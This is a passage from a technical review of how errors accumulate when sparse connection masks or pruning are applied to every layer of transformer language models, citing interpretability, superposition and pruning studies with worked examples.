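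The linear branch can also change sign. If the gate is 5 and the linear value drops from 0.2 to −0.1, the activation goes from 1 to −0.5, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it. GPT-2's neurons can do this only to a much smaller extent, because the negative outputs of their nonlinear function are always small.

The paper is unclear about whether the two branches share one list. If each has its own, a neuron could read from up to twice the stated share of its possible inputs, or up to 30% with a 15% mask. Qwen's result would then be even less sparse than the table shows.

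Gating may not be the main cause either. Qwen's middle layers already scored lower than its other layers in the single-neuron test, which left the linear branch unmasked. Masking only the gates in every layer would show how much the linear branch adds.

### Depth, size or architecture

In the GPT-2 family, the transition moves from below 10% in the two smaller models to around 15% in the two larger ones. This is what one would expect if errors compound, since the larger models have more layers for an error to pass through. But from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 XL, while the number of layers quadruples, the residual stream also becomes about twice as wide, and a last-layer neuron has almost nine times as many upstream components. Because all three increase together, comparing these four models can't establish which change matters.

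The reported ranges also don't change steadily with the number of layers. GPT-2 Medium has twice as many layers as GPT-2 Small but the same range, and GPT-2 XL has twelve more layers than GPT-2 Large with no reported difference. The ranges are wide enough that they could hide a gradual trend. The higher figure may also have an explanation other than compounding. If variance lists work better in larger models, the two curves would approach each other sooner even if the targeted lists were just as good as before.

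GPT-2 Medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B make a better comparison because both have 24 layers and their last-layer neurons have similar numbers of upstream components. The transition comes between 5% and 10% in one and between 15% and 25% in the other, so depth can't explain the difference. Architecture and training seem to matter at least as much as depth, but with only one Qwen model, it's hard to say which feature is responsible.

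A cleaner test of depth would mask 12, 24, 36 and then all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. Width and training would stay the same, so a transition that rose with the number of masked layers would be evidence for an effect of depth. Distinguishing inherited errors from a larger number of new ones would still require the extra experiment described above.

Results on a related kind of sparsity point the other way on the share of neurons needed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many FFN blocks, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those experts raised the loss by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) took the same 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open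 models need to keep on each token. The share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model of Google's Gemma 3 family to 21.5% in the largest, and it also fell with size in the three other dense families.

These experiments choose which neurons to remove separately for each token and remove them entirely, whereas Knittel and Pfister cut connections using the same lists for every text. Removing a neuron only on tokens where it is barely active is much easier than removing it on all tokens. So larger models may well need a smaller share of their neurons on any one token but a larger share of their connections when the lists are fixed. The absolute numbers rise in both cases. inneratom-ai found that the neurons needed per token grew from about 14,000 to about 286,000 across Gemma 3, and the last-layer lists in the table grow from a few thousand components in GPT-2 Small to more than 56,000 in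 GPT-2 XL.

### What still reads the whole stream

The masks apply only to the inputs of FFN neurons. Attention blocks and the final readout still read the complete altered stream. In GPT-2, each layer has 4d FFN neurons, where d is the width of the stream, and computes 3d query, key and value components from the stream. The test therefore masks the inputs of four out of every seven units that read the stream within the layers.

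Because attention remains dense, components dropped from a neuron's list can still affect the neuron indirectly. Suppose the list leaves out component s. An attention block between s and the neuron can read s from the residual stream and write an output that depends on it. If the list includes that output, s still affects the neuron. A successful all-layer test therefore supports the claim that sparse direct connections into FFN neurons are enough when attention remains dense. Knittel and Pfister leave a similar analysis of attention heads to future work.

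The masked model is still large. When the masks keep 10% of the connections, each component feeds about one in ten of the later neurons on average. GPT-2 Small has about 807 million direct connections into its FFN neurons, counting every pair of an upstream component and a target neuron, so 10% is about 81 million. The original model produces all 807 million from only 28 million FFN input weights and the components' output vectors, so storing the kept connections separately would take more memory than before. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, 15% of the connections is about 8.7 billion.

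Knittel and Pfister acknowledge several other limits. They tested no instruction-tuned models and no model above 1.5 billion parameters. They used one text collection for both the activation statistics and the evaluation. They ran no downstream tasks, such as answering questions, and they warn that overall perplexity can hide changes on particular tasks or inputs. Perplexity can also overstate how much ability a model has lost. *Prox* (2026), which describes a method for skipping weak FFN activations, reports that such skipping sharply raised the perplexity of Gemma 3 12B, while its accuracy on downstream tasks stayed high.

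### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the all-layer test by early December 2026. The closest follow-up is an engineering paper, *Affinity-Aware Sharding for Delayed Tensor Parallelism* (De Reynal, 2026), which studied a way to run a model on several chips without making each chip wait for the others. Every chip holds some of the attention heads and some of the FFN neurons of each layer. An FFN neuron receives the output of the preceding attention block on time only from heads on its own chip, and the rest arrives one step late. With four chips, the neuron misses three quarters of the latest attention block's output but receives all older outputs.

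De Reynal cites the sparse connections that Knittel and Pfister found as a reason this can work, and measured something similar in Qwen3-0.6B, where each layer has eight groups of attention heads. If FFN neurons depended on all eight equally, each group would account for 12.5% of the dependence. The most influential group accounted for 27% to 64% on average, depending on the layer. This is consistent with neurons having selective inputs, but each group contains 256 attention dimensions, and the measurement covers only the step from an attention block to the next FFN block.

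The all-layer result was much worse than in GPT-2. Before any retraining, the chip arrangement that kept the most dependent neurons and heads together raised the model's perplexity from 12.8 to 731. An FFN neuron in the last layer was missing only 1,536 of about 140,000 upstream components, or roughly 1%. The cut was harsher than a mask because the missing inputs came from the nearest block, nothing replaced them (not even an average), and attention blocks lost inputs as well. Neurons in early layers also lost a much larger share of their inputs. Still, a model can fail badly even when some of its neurons keep 99% of their inputs, so the share kept is of little use unless we also know which inputs are gone and what replaces them.

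Most of the damage was easy to repair, with perplexity down to 17 after 1,000 steps of retraining. The damage before retraining did not predict which arrangement would end up best. De Reynal concludes that a few large disruptions cause most of the initial damage. If the same is true of the masked GPT-2 and Qwen models, a steep rise in perplexity could come from a few badly masked neurons even if most lists are adequate.

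Qwen3-0.6B has neurons that could cause such a failure. De Reynal found six in layer 2 that together write a value of about 7,000 into a single entry of the stream on punctuation-like tokens, and later attention layers rely on it. Two attention heads drive these neurons almost entirely. Their pre-activations look ordinary and only their outputs are extreme, so they didn't stand out on a score based on contributions to the pre-activation, which the relevance score also uses. Knittel and Pfister give every neuron in a layer the same number of inputs, so their masks would treat these six like any others, although a 10% error in their combined output would shift that entry by about 700. Future work could check whether Qwen2.5-0.5B has similar neurons and whether giving them longer input lists lowers its transition.

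In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) instead look for fixed connections that could be removed permanently. Superposition creates these connections as a side effect, and they are irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour. Removing them would leave a sparser model that is easier to interpret. The model studied is a transformer with a single layer, which makes it possible to examine individual connections closely but not to test whether errors grow across layers.

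## How deviations grow or shrink on their way through the layers

Small errors may grow or shrink with depth, depending on how much error each layer adds and how it changes the error that reaches it. Knittel and Pfister expect errors to multiply, but in a residual network they can also add up, cancel or fade.

### One step of the recursion

Let x be the stream before a layer and F(x) everything that the layer's attention and FFN blocks add to it, so that the stream after the layer is x + F(x). In the masked model the layer starts from x + e, where e is the deviation inherited from earlier layers, and masking changes F into a slightly different function F*. Subtracting the original stream from the altered one gives

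new deviation = e + [F(x + e) − F(x)] + [F*(x + e) − F(x + e)]

The first bracket is the original layer's response to a wrong input. The second is the fresh error n, the difference between the masked and unmasked layer when both start from the same altered stream. If e is small, the response is nearly proportional to it and equals J e, where J is the Jacobian, a table of slopes showing how much each output entry changes per unit of change in each input entry. This gives the first-order recursion:

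e(after) ≈ (I + J) e(before) + n

The identity matrix I stands for the residual connection, which carries the old deviation forward unchanged. Masked neurons read individual components rather than the whole stream, so n also depends on which components contain the deviation.

Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, derives a similar formula for the rounding errors of low-precision arithmetic. In Baek's bound, each layer multiplies the incoming error by at most 1 + ρ, where ρ is the largest factor by which J can stretch any vector. The bound is very loose, because with ρ = 0.5 it lets an error from the first of 48 layers grow about 190 million times, which could happen only if the error pointed in the most stretched direction at every later layer. The bound still has some predictive value. In GPT-2, a risk score that included amplification by later layers correlated positively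 with the measured error in all 18 runs and did better than a score without amplification in 17.

The direction of the response matters as much as its size, because

|e + Je|² = |e|² + |Je|² + 2 e · Je

If a layer adds a vector to a deviation that is 30% as long and at right angles to it, the deviation becomes 4.4% longer. 48 such layers would make it almost eight times as long. A layer can shrink a deviation only by adding a vector that points partly against it.

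### Forty-eight layers with an error of 2% each

Suppose that each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers adds a fresh error of 2% of the stream's length, that this length stays constant, and that each layer multiplies the length of the incoming deviation by the same gain g. If all the errors point the same way, their lengths add:

total = 2% × (1 + g + g² + … + g⁴⁷)

If they are independent, their squares add instead, and the total is typically 2% × √(1 + g² + g⁴ + … + g⁹⁴).

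| Gain per layer | Independent errors | Aligned errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6% | 37% |
| 1.00 | 14% | 96% |
| 1.05 | 65% | 376% |

With a gain of 0.95, the aligned total cannot exceed 40% at any depth, because at 40% each layer removes as much error as it adds. With a gain of 1.05, the total has no limit, and the first layer's 2% alone grows to about 20%. Raising the gain from 0.95 to 1.05 makes the total about ten times as large in both columns, so a rough estimate of the gain isn't enough to predict whether a set of masks will work.

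Assuming that the stream has constant length may overstate how much the relative deviation grows with depth. If each layer writes an independent vector of length 1 with an independent error of length 0.1, then after 48 layers the stream has a length of about 6.9 and the deviation is about 0.69. The deviation is still 10% of the stream's length, even without any correction by later layers. If the errors all pointed in the same direction, it would be 69%.

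### Normalisation and nonlinear functions

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) work out how each part of a transformer layer changes a small deviation. One part, RMSNorm, divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries. This removes the part of a deviation that points along the stream and divides the rest by this root mean square. If the stream is (3, 4), adding (0.3, 0.4) makes it 10% longer without turning it, so the normalised vector stays the same. Adding (−0.4, 0.3) turns the stream, and this change reaches the next block divided by about 3.5. GPT-2's LayerNorm works the same way after subtracting the average entry.

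Normalisation applies only to the inputs to the blocks. The residual connection bypasses it and carries the whole deviation forward. Normalisation can also enlarge errors, because it divides a shorter stream by a smaller number, which makes everything in the stream contribute more. It would cancel a proportional shrinkage of the entire stream, but masks never change the token embedding. If they weaken the FFN outputs, the embedding gets too much weight in the normalised result.

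A neuron's nonlinear function can shrink a deviation. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function that is almost flat for clearly negative inputs. An error that moves a neuron's pre-activation from −4 to −3.5 changes its activation by less than 0.001, while an error that moves it from 3 to 3.5 changes the activation by about 0.5. Since most neurons are nearly inactive on any given token, many small deviations almost disappear at this step, while those in strongly active neurons pass through almost unchanged.

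Attention has a similar flat region when a head puts almost all its weight on one token. Jaca and colleagues found little sign of this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The entropy of its attention patterns, which measures how widely attention is spread across tokens, stayed between 40% and 80% of the maximum. A deviation can therefore change which tokens a head attends to as well as the values it retrieves from them.

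In the same model, the FFN block amplified deviations in the worst-case direction in every layer, and amplified random deviations on average in all but the first few layers. These measurements are relative to the block's normalised input, so they overstate growth in the residual stream. If the stream's root mean square is 10 and a block amplifies the deviation in its normalised input by a factor of 1.5, the block's output changes by only 15% of the original deviation in the stream.

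The linear approximation fails when a deviation is large enough to switch a neuron on or off. At a pre-activation of −1, GELU has a slope of about −0.08, so the approximation predicts that a deviation of +3 will lower the activation by 0.25. But the deviation raises the pre-activation to 2, and the activation goes up by 2.1, so even the sign of the prediction is wrong. The 376% in the table shows only that the approximation has broken down, because a deviation almost four times as long as the stream is far too large for a linear approximation to hold.

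### Following one perturbation through a model

Jaca and colleagues also made small changes to the embedding of a single token and followed them through the layers. The deviation grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. Results were similar in Phi-4-mini-instruct, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters.

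On the plateau, the deviation was proportional to the initial change raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. Doubling the change therefore almost exactly doubled the deviation, as the recursion predicts for small errors. Very small changes did not follow this rule because rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic set a minimum deviation. These rounding errors are a mild, natural example of new errors arising in every layer.

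If GPT-2 behaves the same way, the masks in the first few layers are the most dangerous, because their errors go through the growth phase. But the experiment injected only one small perturbation, at the start. When every layer adds its own error, the total may not level off, even if the deviation from a single perturbation does.

Other models don't all absorb errors. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) fed five models text with typos, scanning errors and similar damage, and measured divergence as the angle between clean and damaged representations at each layer. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the initial divergence had shrunk by between a fifth and three fifths by the last layer. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, it hardly shrank for most kinds of damage, and divergence built up with depth. Within the Qwen2.5 family, divergence in the last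 third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the first third at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.9 times at 7 billion and 4.1 times at 14 billion.

This is a reason not to assume that larger models suppress errors better. But it isn't a direct measurement of the gain, because a typo changes the input, and there may be good reason for a model to represent "form" and "from" differently all the way to the output.

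Errors that arise near the end have few layers after them that could correct them. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped a single bit in one activation while a model was producing the first token of its answer. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Phi-3.5-mini scored 85.2% without faults. It scored between 81.3% and 82.2% with a fault in any of the first 29 blocks, and about 80.2% to 80.4% with a fault in one of the last three. In the other two models they tested, accuracy also fell when the fault was in the last three or four blocks.

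Huang and colleagues conclude that intermediate layers partly correct errors, but that too few layers follow the last few blocks for this to work there. However, late faults cause a loss only one or two percentage points larger than early faults, which themselves cause a loss of about three. This is consistent with the late shrinkage that Jaca and colleagues observed, since the last layers can shrink a deviation that arrives from earlier layers but cannot correct one that starts in the final block.

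### Why computing in superposition needs correction

Work on superposition gives a theoretical reason to expect some error correction in trained models. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies idealised networks with more yes-or-no features than dimensions. For every pair of features, such as "French" and "inside quotation marks", a layer might compute whether both are present. In a network of width d, interference causes an error on the order of 1/√d in each answer, ignoring logarithmic factors.

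These slightly wrong answers are tolerable for one layer, but if the next layer computes with them, the error can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow every computing layer with an error-correction layer, which outputs the same features with less interference. This doubles the network's depth, and the corrected network can handle up to about d^1.5 features at each step.

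The correction works only if the incoming error is already small. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) restates the limit, which is roughly d^(1/4)/√F for a model of width d with F features, few of them active at once. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the interference from one layer of GPT-2 XL, whose width is 1,600, is about 0.025. The correction layer tolerates an error of 0.05 with 16,000 features but only 0.025 with 64,000, which is no more than the interference from one layer. The omitted constants could be large, so only the trend is meaningful. It suggests that a model with spare capacity could absorb the extra errors that masks cause, while a model that already holds as many features as it can could not.

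The accumulation of noise is easy to underestimate. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extended the theory from single logical operations to many small networks that share one large network. It required each small network to tolerate some noise and estimated that interference could stay below that level. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) found that the calculation for several layers was wrong and that errors in the original design "blow up too much".

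A small network's weights remain in the large network even when the small network isn't in use, so they keep transmitting errors. With T small networks of width d inside a large one of width D, the error grows, on a pessimistic estimate, by a factor of √(Td/D) per layer. For 1,000 networks of width 10 in a large network of width 1,000, that is a factor of 3.2 per layer and 100,000 over ten layers. The revised design avoids this growth by making unused networks robust to small errors. Neurons that serve only unused networks stay at exactly zero, so they pass no errors on. Errors inherited from earlier layers are still the largest source of error from the second layer onwards.

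Adler and Shavit (2024) likewise argue in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that accumulating errors limited an earlier method to a single layer. Their construction eliminates the error, so it works at any depth.

These designs make short input lists less surprising than superposition alone would suggest. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights, because a neuron with many irrelevant inputs would receive too much interference. Linsefors expects almost any design that computes in superposition over several layers to give each small network only a small fraction of the neurons. This theory gives a reason why a trained transformer might have sparse dependencies, but it doesn't show that one does, because it applies to idealised networks with built-in sparsity. The design by Linsefors and Bushnaq also lacks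 a residual stream.

### Stable regions and protected directions

If models correct errors, small changes to the stream should have little effect on the output. Hänni and colleagues cite follow-up work by Heimersheim and Mendel that found this pattern, called an activation plateau, in GPT-2 Small, one of the models in the mask experiments.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for plateaus in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the last token after the first layer for two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt ending in "in" instead of "very". They then moved the first prompt's stream towards the second's in 50 steps and measured the change at the end of the model.

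For dissimilar prompts, the output hardly changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle and then levelled off. For similar prompts, it changed almost evenly. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps became sharper with training and with model size, while models with random weights responded almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat stretches as stable regions, where different activations lead to nearly the same prediction. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

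This fits the proportional response that Jaca and colleagues measured. Inside a region, a small deviation can have an effect that is proportional to its size and still tiny compared with the jump at the boundary. A masked model could therefore tolerate the errors of many layers and then change its prediction abruptly when the next few push it over a boundary. Perplexity would rise at an accelerating rate as more tokens crossed. Knittel and Pfister found an accelerating rise, though ordinary compounding of errors could also produce it.

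Stability could also be a general insensitivity unrelated to correcting interference. A correction mechanism should suppress random mixtures of features but let real features through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated the residual stream in an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and found the angle at which the response near the end of the model passed a threshold. They did this for pairs of directions and for mixtures of the two directions in each pair.

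Their measure is an exponent p. If p is 2, only the overall size of a perturbation matters, so a mixture of two directions crosses the threshold as easily as either direction alone. If p is larger, the model is more sensitive to the pure directions than to mixtures. They built candidate feature directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They also tried two automatic methods, MELBO, which searches for directions with large downstream effects, and sparse autoencoders, which learn to split activations into features.

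| Directions tested in Gemma-2-9B | Median p |
|---|---|
| Pairs of prompts differing in one concept | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.16 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.02 |
| Main directions of variation in the activations | 1.97 |

The difference is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs to be only about 5% larger than a pure one to cross the threshold. The true effect may be stronger, because the candidates probably match the model's real features imperfectly. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but only between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

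Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might instead reflect general robustness acquired in training, or a tendency to return unusual activations to the normal range. Either way, their results imply that the direction of a mask's error matters. The model is most sensitive to error along a direction such as "French", which results when masks remove part of the input to every neuron that responds to French. It is slightly less sensitive to the mixed error that results when masks disturb many neurons in unrelated ways.

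### Self-repair when every neuron is masked

Self-repair is a change in later components that partly makes up for an ablated one. Suppose neuron C receives the sum of two earlier neurons, A and B, which normally contribute 4 and 1. Researchers ablate A by setting it to its average, 0. B takes input from A, and its contribution rises to 3 in response. C then receives 3 instead of the 1 it would have received without self-repair.

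Redundancy can have the same effect without any component changing. Removing one of the six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an" did almost no damage, perhaps because the other five were enough. Normalisation can also partly compensate for a removed component, because the removal often reduces the norm of the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up the remaining contributions.

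The all-layer test can block self-repair at several points. If A isn't on B's list, B receives A's average on every token and can't respond to the loss of A. If A is on the list, B's other inputs are still incomplete, so its response may be wrong. Even a correct response may not reach C, because the relevance score uses variances from the intact model, where A works normally and B barely changes. B gets a low score, so C's list probably leaves it out. C then receives 0 from A and 1 from B, which is B's usual average, although B has risen to 3.

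Some repair can survive, because attention blocks and the final readout still read the whole stream. But any repair that remained was not enough to prevent the damage Knittel and Pfister saw after masking a random 25% of connections. They didn't test for self-repair directly. One could do so by measuring the variances again in the masked model and rebuilding the lists. If backup neurons had become active, they would score higher, and perplexity should fall at the same list length.

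### How mask errors differ from injected noise

The perturbation experiments each introduce one disturbance at one place, whereas the all-layer test disturbs the whole network.

| Experiment | Where the error enters | Affected tokens | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janiak and colleagues | Stream after the first layer | Last | Shift towards another prompt's activation |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Stream in an early layer | Usually the last | Rotation towards a chosen direction |
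| Jaca and colleagues | Embedding | One | Small shift |
| Huang and colleagues | One activation in one block | Last token of the prompt | Flipped bit |
| All-layer masks | Inputs of every FFN neuron | All | Depends on the dropped inputs |

An injected perturbation passes through an otherwise normal network, so intact layers can correct it. In the all-layer test, the FFN neurons that would have to correct the errors also have incomplete inputs. The errors occur at every token position, and attention can carry them between positions.

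Mask errors also depend on the text. Experimenters can choose the size of injected noise, but a mask's error varies from token to token with the dropped inputs, and the average can be small even when a few errors are very large. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a single idealised layer. When many decisions depend on the same superposed features, their errors aren't independent, and a rare input can cause many of them at once.

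The total error also depends on whether errors in different layers are correlated. A component that scores low for many neurons may be missing from their lists in many layers, so the same unusual activation causes related errors in each. In the example of 48 layers with a gain of 1, a correlation of only 0.1 between the errors of any two layers raises the total from 14% to 33%. We can't tell where real masks fall between the independent and aligned cases, because Knittel and Pfister don't report the direction of the errors.

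However, a deviation does not always make the model worse. For example, removing one of the interference connections that Turner and colleagues studied counts as a deviation from the original model even if the prediction improves.

Masks can also introduce a systematic bias, which zero-mean noise in the stream wouldn't do to the same extent. Suppose a neuron outputs its pre-activation when that is positive and zero otherwise. If the pre-activation is 3 on half of all tokens and −3 on the rest, the average activation is 1.5. A mask that removes two thirds of the variation changes these pre-activations to 1 and −1. Their average error is still zero, but the average activation falls to 0.5. The neuron therefore writes too little to the stream on average, and this shortfall doesn't cancel over tokens. Adding the missing average back to each neuron's output would remove the bias without lengthening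 any list, so a fair test of sparse explanations could include that correction.

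## What pruning every layer shows about accumulated error

Pruning deletes weights from a trained model to make it smaller or faster. Like the all-layer masks, it disturbs every layer at once. Researchers have tried it on many more models, some with over 70 billion parameters. Pruning papers use "sparsity" for the fraction removed, so a model at 70% sparsity keeps 30% of its weights.

### Deleting a weight and masking an input

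An FFN neuron in GPT-2 Small reads the residual stream through 768 weights, one for each entry. Deleting a weight removes that entry from the neuron's input, whichever components wrote to it. A mask removes one component's contribution to all 768 entries and leaves the weights unchanged.

For example, a neuron might have input weights (1, 1) on a stream with two entries. Component P writes (2, −2) to the stream and component Q writes (1, 1). Their dot products with the weights are 0 and 2, so the neuron responds to Q but not to P, and a mask that drops P doesn't affect it. Deleting the neuron's second weight changes the dot products to 2 and 1, which halves the connection to Q and creates a strong connection to P.

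A single deletion therefore changes the contributions of almost all upstream components, and no set of deletions can reproduce a typical mask. A 10% mask for a last-layer neuron drops about 38,700 inputs. To match it, the neuron's weights would need a dot product of zero with the output vector of every dropped input. Only all-zero weights meet that condition, unless those output vectors are all orthogonal to some direction in the stream.

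Pruning is also harsher because it usually puts nothing in place of what it deletes, while a mask substitutes an average, and because it removes weights from attention blocks and the neurons' output vectors as well. But some pruning methods adjust the surviving weights to compensate, which Knittel and Pfister don't do.

The percentages are therefore not comparable. In *Building a Nested LADDER for LLM Unstructured Post-Training Pruning*, Cuadrado Ávila, Gollini Navarrete and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tried a further cut in each layer, measured the damage to the whole model and kept the least harmful cut. Even with this search, removing 90% of the weights raised the perplexity of OPT-1.3B, a Meta model, from 14.7 to 2,238. GPT-2 Small, by contrast, is only at the start of its transition when it has 10% of its connections. Pruning can still show how errors from many layers combine.

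### The argument for an error explosion

Most pruning methods work on one weight matrix at a time. They run some sample text, the calibration data, through the model and try to keep the matrix's output close to the original. The layer-wise reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences:

error = ‖W X − W′ X′‖²

W and X are the original weights and inputs, and W′ and X′ are those of the pruned model. If X′ equals X, as in the single-neuron test, the error comes only from the layer's own missing weights. In the all-layer test, X′ comes from earlier pruned layers, so the error also includes what those layers introduced.

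Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective*, argue that inherited error causes a "reconstruction error explosion". In their first theorem, they show that removing more weights from a layer increases that layer's own error, assuming that the extra error points in roughly the same direction as the existing error. That assumption is plausible but fails when two deleted contributions cancel.

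Their theorem on accumulation gives a lower bound on the error of the next layer:

error(next layer) > σ² × error(this layer)

Here σ is the smallest non-zero singular value of the next layer's pruned matrix, roughly the smallest factor by which the matrix can scale a vector without erasing part of that vector. More error in one layer therefore raises the minimum error in the next.

This guarantee is much weaker than a claim that error explodes. If σ is 0.1, the bound guarantees only that at least 1% of the squared error survives, so the error could shrink at every layer and the theorem would still hold. The proof also treats each layer as a single matrix, without nonlinear functions or a residual connection, and omits the term that is negative when new and inherited errors partly cancel.

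The supporting lemma isn't true for every matrix either. A matrix with the single row (1, 0) has a σ of 1, so by the lemma a deviation of (0, 1) should produce an output of length at least 1, but the actual output is 0. Any matrix with fewer outputs than inputs maps some nonzero deviations to 0, and the matrix that an FFN block uses to write to the stream is one of these.

The practical advice that Huang and colleagues draw from the theory has held up better. They remove the smallest share of weights from the first layer and increase that share by a fixed step with each layer. With 32 layers, an average of 70% and a step of one percentage point, the first layer loses 54.5% of its weights and the last loses 85.5%. They tested this on Llama-2-7B, using Wanda to choose which weights to remove within each layer. Before pruning, the model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles,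 is about 5.1.

| Weights removed | Perplexity, equal share in every layer | Perplexity, increasing shares |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.92 | 6.82 |
| 60% | 10.96 | 9.15 |
| 70% | 74.26 | 22.16 |
| 80% | 1,981 | 425 |

They chose the step size by perplexity on WikiText-2, which favours their method somewhat. But a search over 1,000 other allocations got perplexity no lower than 22.10 at 70% sparsity, so a simple increasing sequence seems close to the best possible for this model.

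Protecting early layers would help if errors compound, because an early error passes through more layers. It would also help if early layers did more important work, so the table can't establish which is the cause. According to another theorem, removing an increasing share of weights from layer to layer gives a lower total reconstruction error than any other pattern. But in a later comparison, when SparseGPT removed 70% of OPT-6.7B's weights, perplexity was worse with increasing shares (24.3) than with equal ones (20.8). This makes the theorem less useful as a guide to pruning, but doesn't refute it, because perplexity and total reconstruction error are different measures.

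### Later layers that absorb an error

Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*. They also tested how an error from a single layer travels by adding random noise to that layer's output and leaving every other layer intact. They then measured the relative error, which is the length of the deviation divided by the length of the original stream.

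The noise was 1% as long as the stream, a size chosen to match the scale of errors from pruning. In Llama-2-7B, later layers mostly amplified noise that entered early. When noise entered in the middle or late layers, its relative size fell steadily with depth, and the stream turned back towards its original direction. Layers only a few positions apart could differ considerably. When the noise was 0.01% as long as the stream, the relative error grew with depth wherever the noise entered.

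Jing and colleagues conclude that the network actively absorbs large errors through its nonlinear parts, such as normalisation and attention. However, the relative error can also fall without any correction. Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and an error shifts it to (10, 1). If the next layer adds (10, 0) to both versions, they become (20, 0) and (20, 1). The relative error halves and the angle between the two versions nearly halves, but the deviation is still (0, 1).

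Dilution alone would reduce small noise just as effectively as large noise, so something else must explain why noise of 0.01% grows. Rounding may be part of the explanation. Jing and colleagues used 16-bit arithmetic, which can round a number by up to about 0.05%, five times the size of their smallest noise. They argue that the gradual change between the two patterns rules out numerical artefacts, but a constant background of rounding error would also produce a gradual change. Repeating the test in 32-bit arithmetic would settle whether rounding contributes to the growth.

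The differences between neighbouring layers are harder to explain by dilution. Jing and colleagues used these differences to move some of the pruning from layers whose errors grew to layers whose errors shrank. At 70% removal, this lowered the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 30.6 to 23.2 for one existing allocation method, while random adjustments raised it to 36.7 on average. In Llama-2-13B, however, the same adjustment hardly changed perplexity, and average accuracy on seven tasks dropped from 47.4% to 39.2%.

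### Whether the two results conflict

The explosion argument concerns absolute squared error when every layer is pruned, while the absorption result concerns the relative error from one disturbance. Suppose the length of the residual stream vector grows from 10 to 100 through the model, and a deviation grows from 0.5 to 2. The squared error rises sixteenfold, from 0.25 to 4, while the relative error falls from 5% to 2%.

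The total error also depends on the number of sources, so under the error recursion in the previous section, it can rise even if later layers shrink each individual error. Jing and colleagues make the same point and don't think their finding contradicts accumulation. Their finding does weaken the idea that every early error must grow.

Relative error is usually the more informative measure for the all-layer masks because of normalisation. But as in the other injection experiments, the amount of error that intact layers absorb is a best case, and masked layers may absorb less.

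### Repairing the accumulated error

If accumulated error causes much of the damage from pruning, reducing it should improve a pruned model. *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on LLaMA-7B after removing half its weights. The experiment adjusted the remaining weights to reproduce the original model's activations, first one matrix at a time, then in larger parts. The widest version fitted two neighbouring transformer blocks together, each made up of an attention block and an FFN block, and each pair overlapped with the next. In the versions marked "original inputs" below, each part received the unpruned model's activations during fitting.

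The results for Wanda were:

| Weights adjusted together | Error in the final block | Average perplexity | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 3.56 | 9.77 | 54.2% |
| One transformer block | 1.33 | 9.02 | 55.1% |
| One transformer block, original inputs | 0.51 | 8.83 | 56.2% |
| Two overlapping blocks, original inputs | 0.38 | 9.18 | 55.9% |

The unpruned model had a perplexity of 7.71 and an accuracy of 60.0%. Across three pruning methods, the widest fitting reduced the final block's error by 87% to 94% compared with fitting single matrices. Most of the improvement in perplexity came with the larger reductions in error, but the last step made both perplexity and accuracy worse. With SparseGPT, accuracy fell overall from 55.5% to 55.1%, although the error dropped by 87%.

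The main reason seems to be overfitting. For Wanda, the last step lowered the error on the calibration text from 0.51 to 0.38 but raised it on WikiText-2 from 2.23 to 2.48. Text generated by the model itself worked better as additional calibration data. Neuron-specific masks tuned to minimise deviations on one text collection could overfit in the same way.

Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) compare local and accumulated error more directly in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*. They removed two of every four neighbouring weights in Llama-3-8B, then refitted the remaining weights in parts of different sizes. Given correct inputs, all the refitted versions had similar errors in each matrix. When the whole pruned model ran normally, the version refitted one matrix at a time drifted much further from the original than the others. Its perplexity was 19.2, compared with 10.7 when they refitted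 each attention block and each FFN block as a unit.

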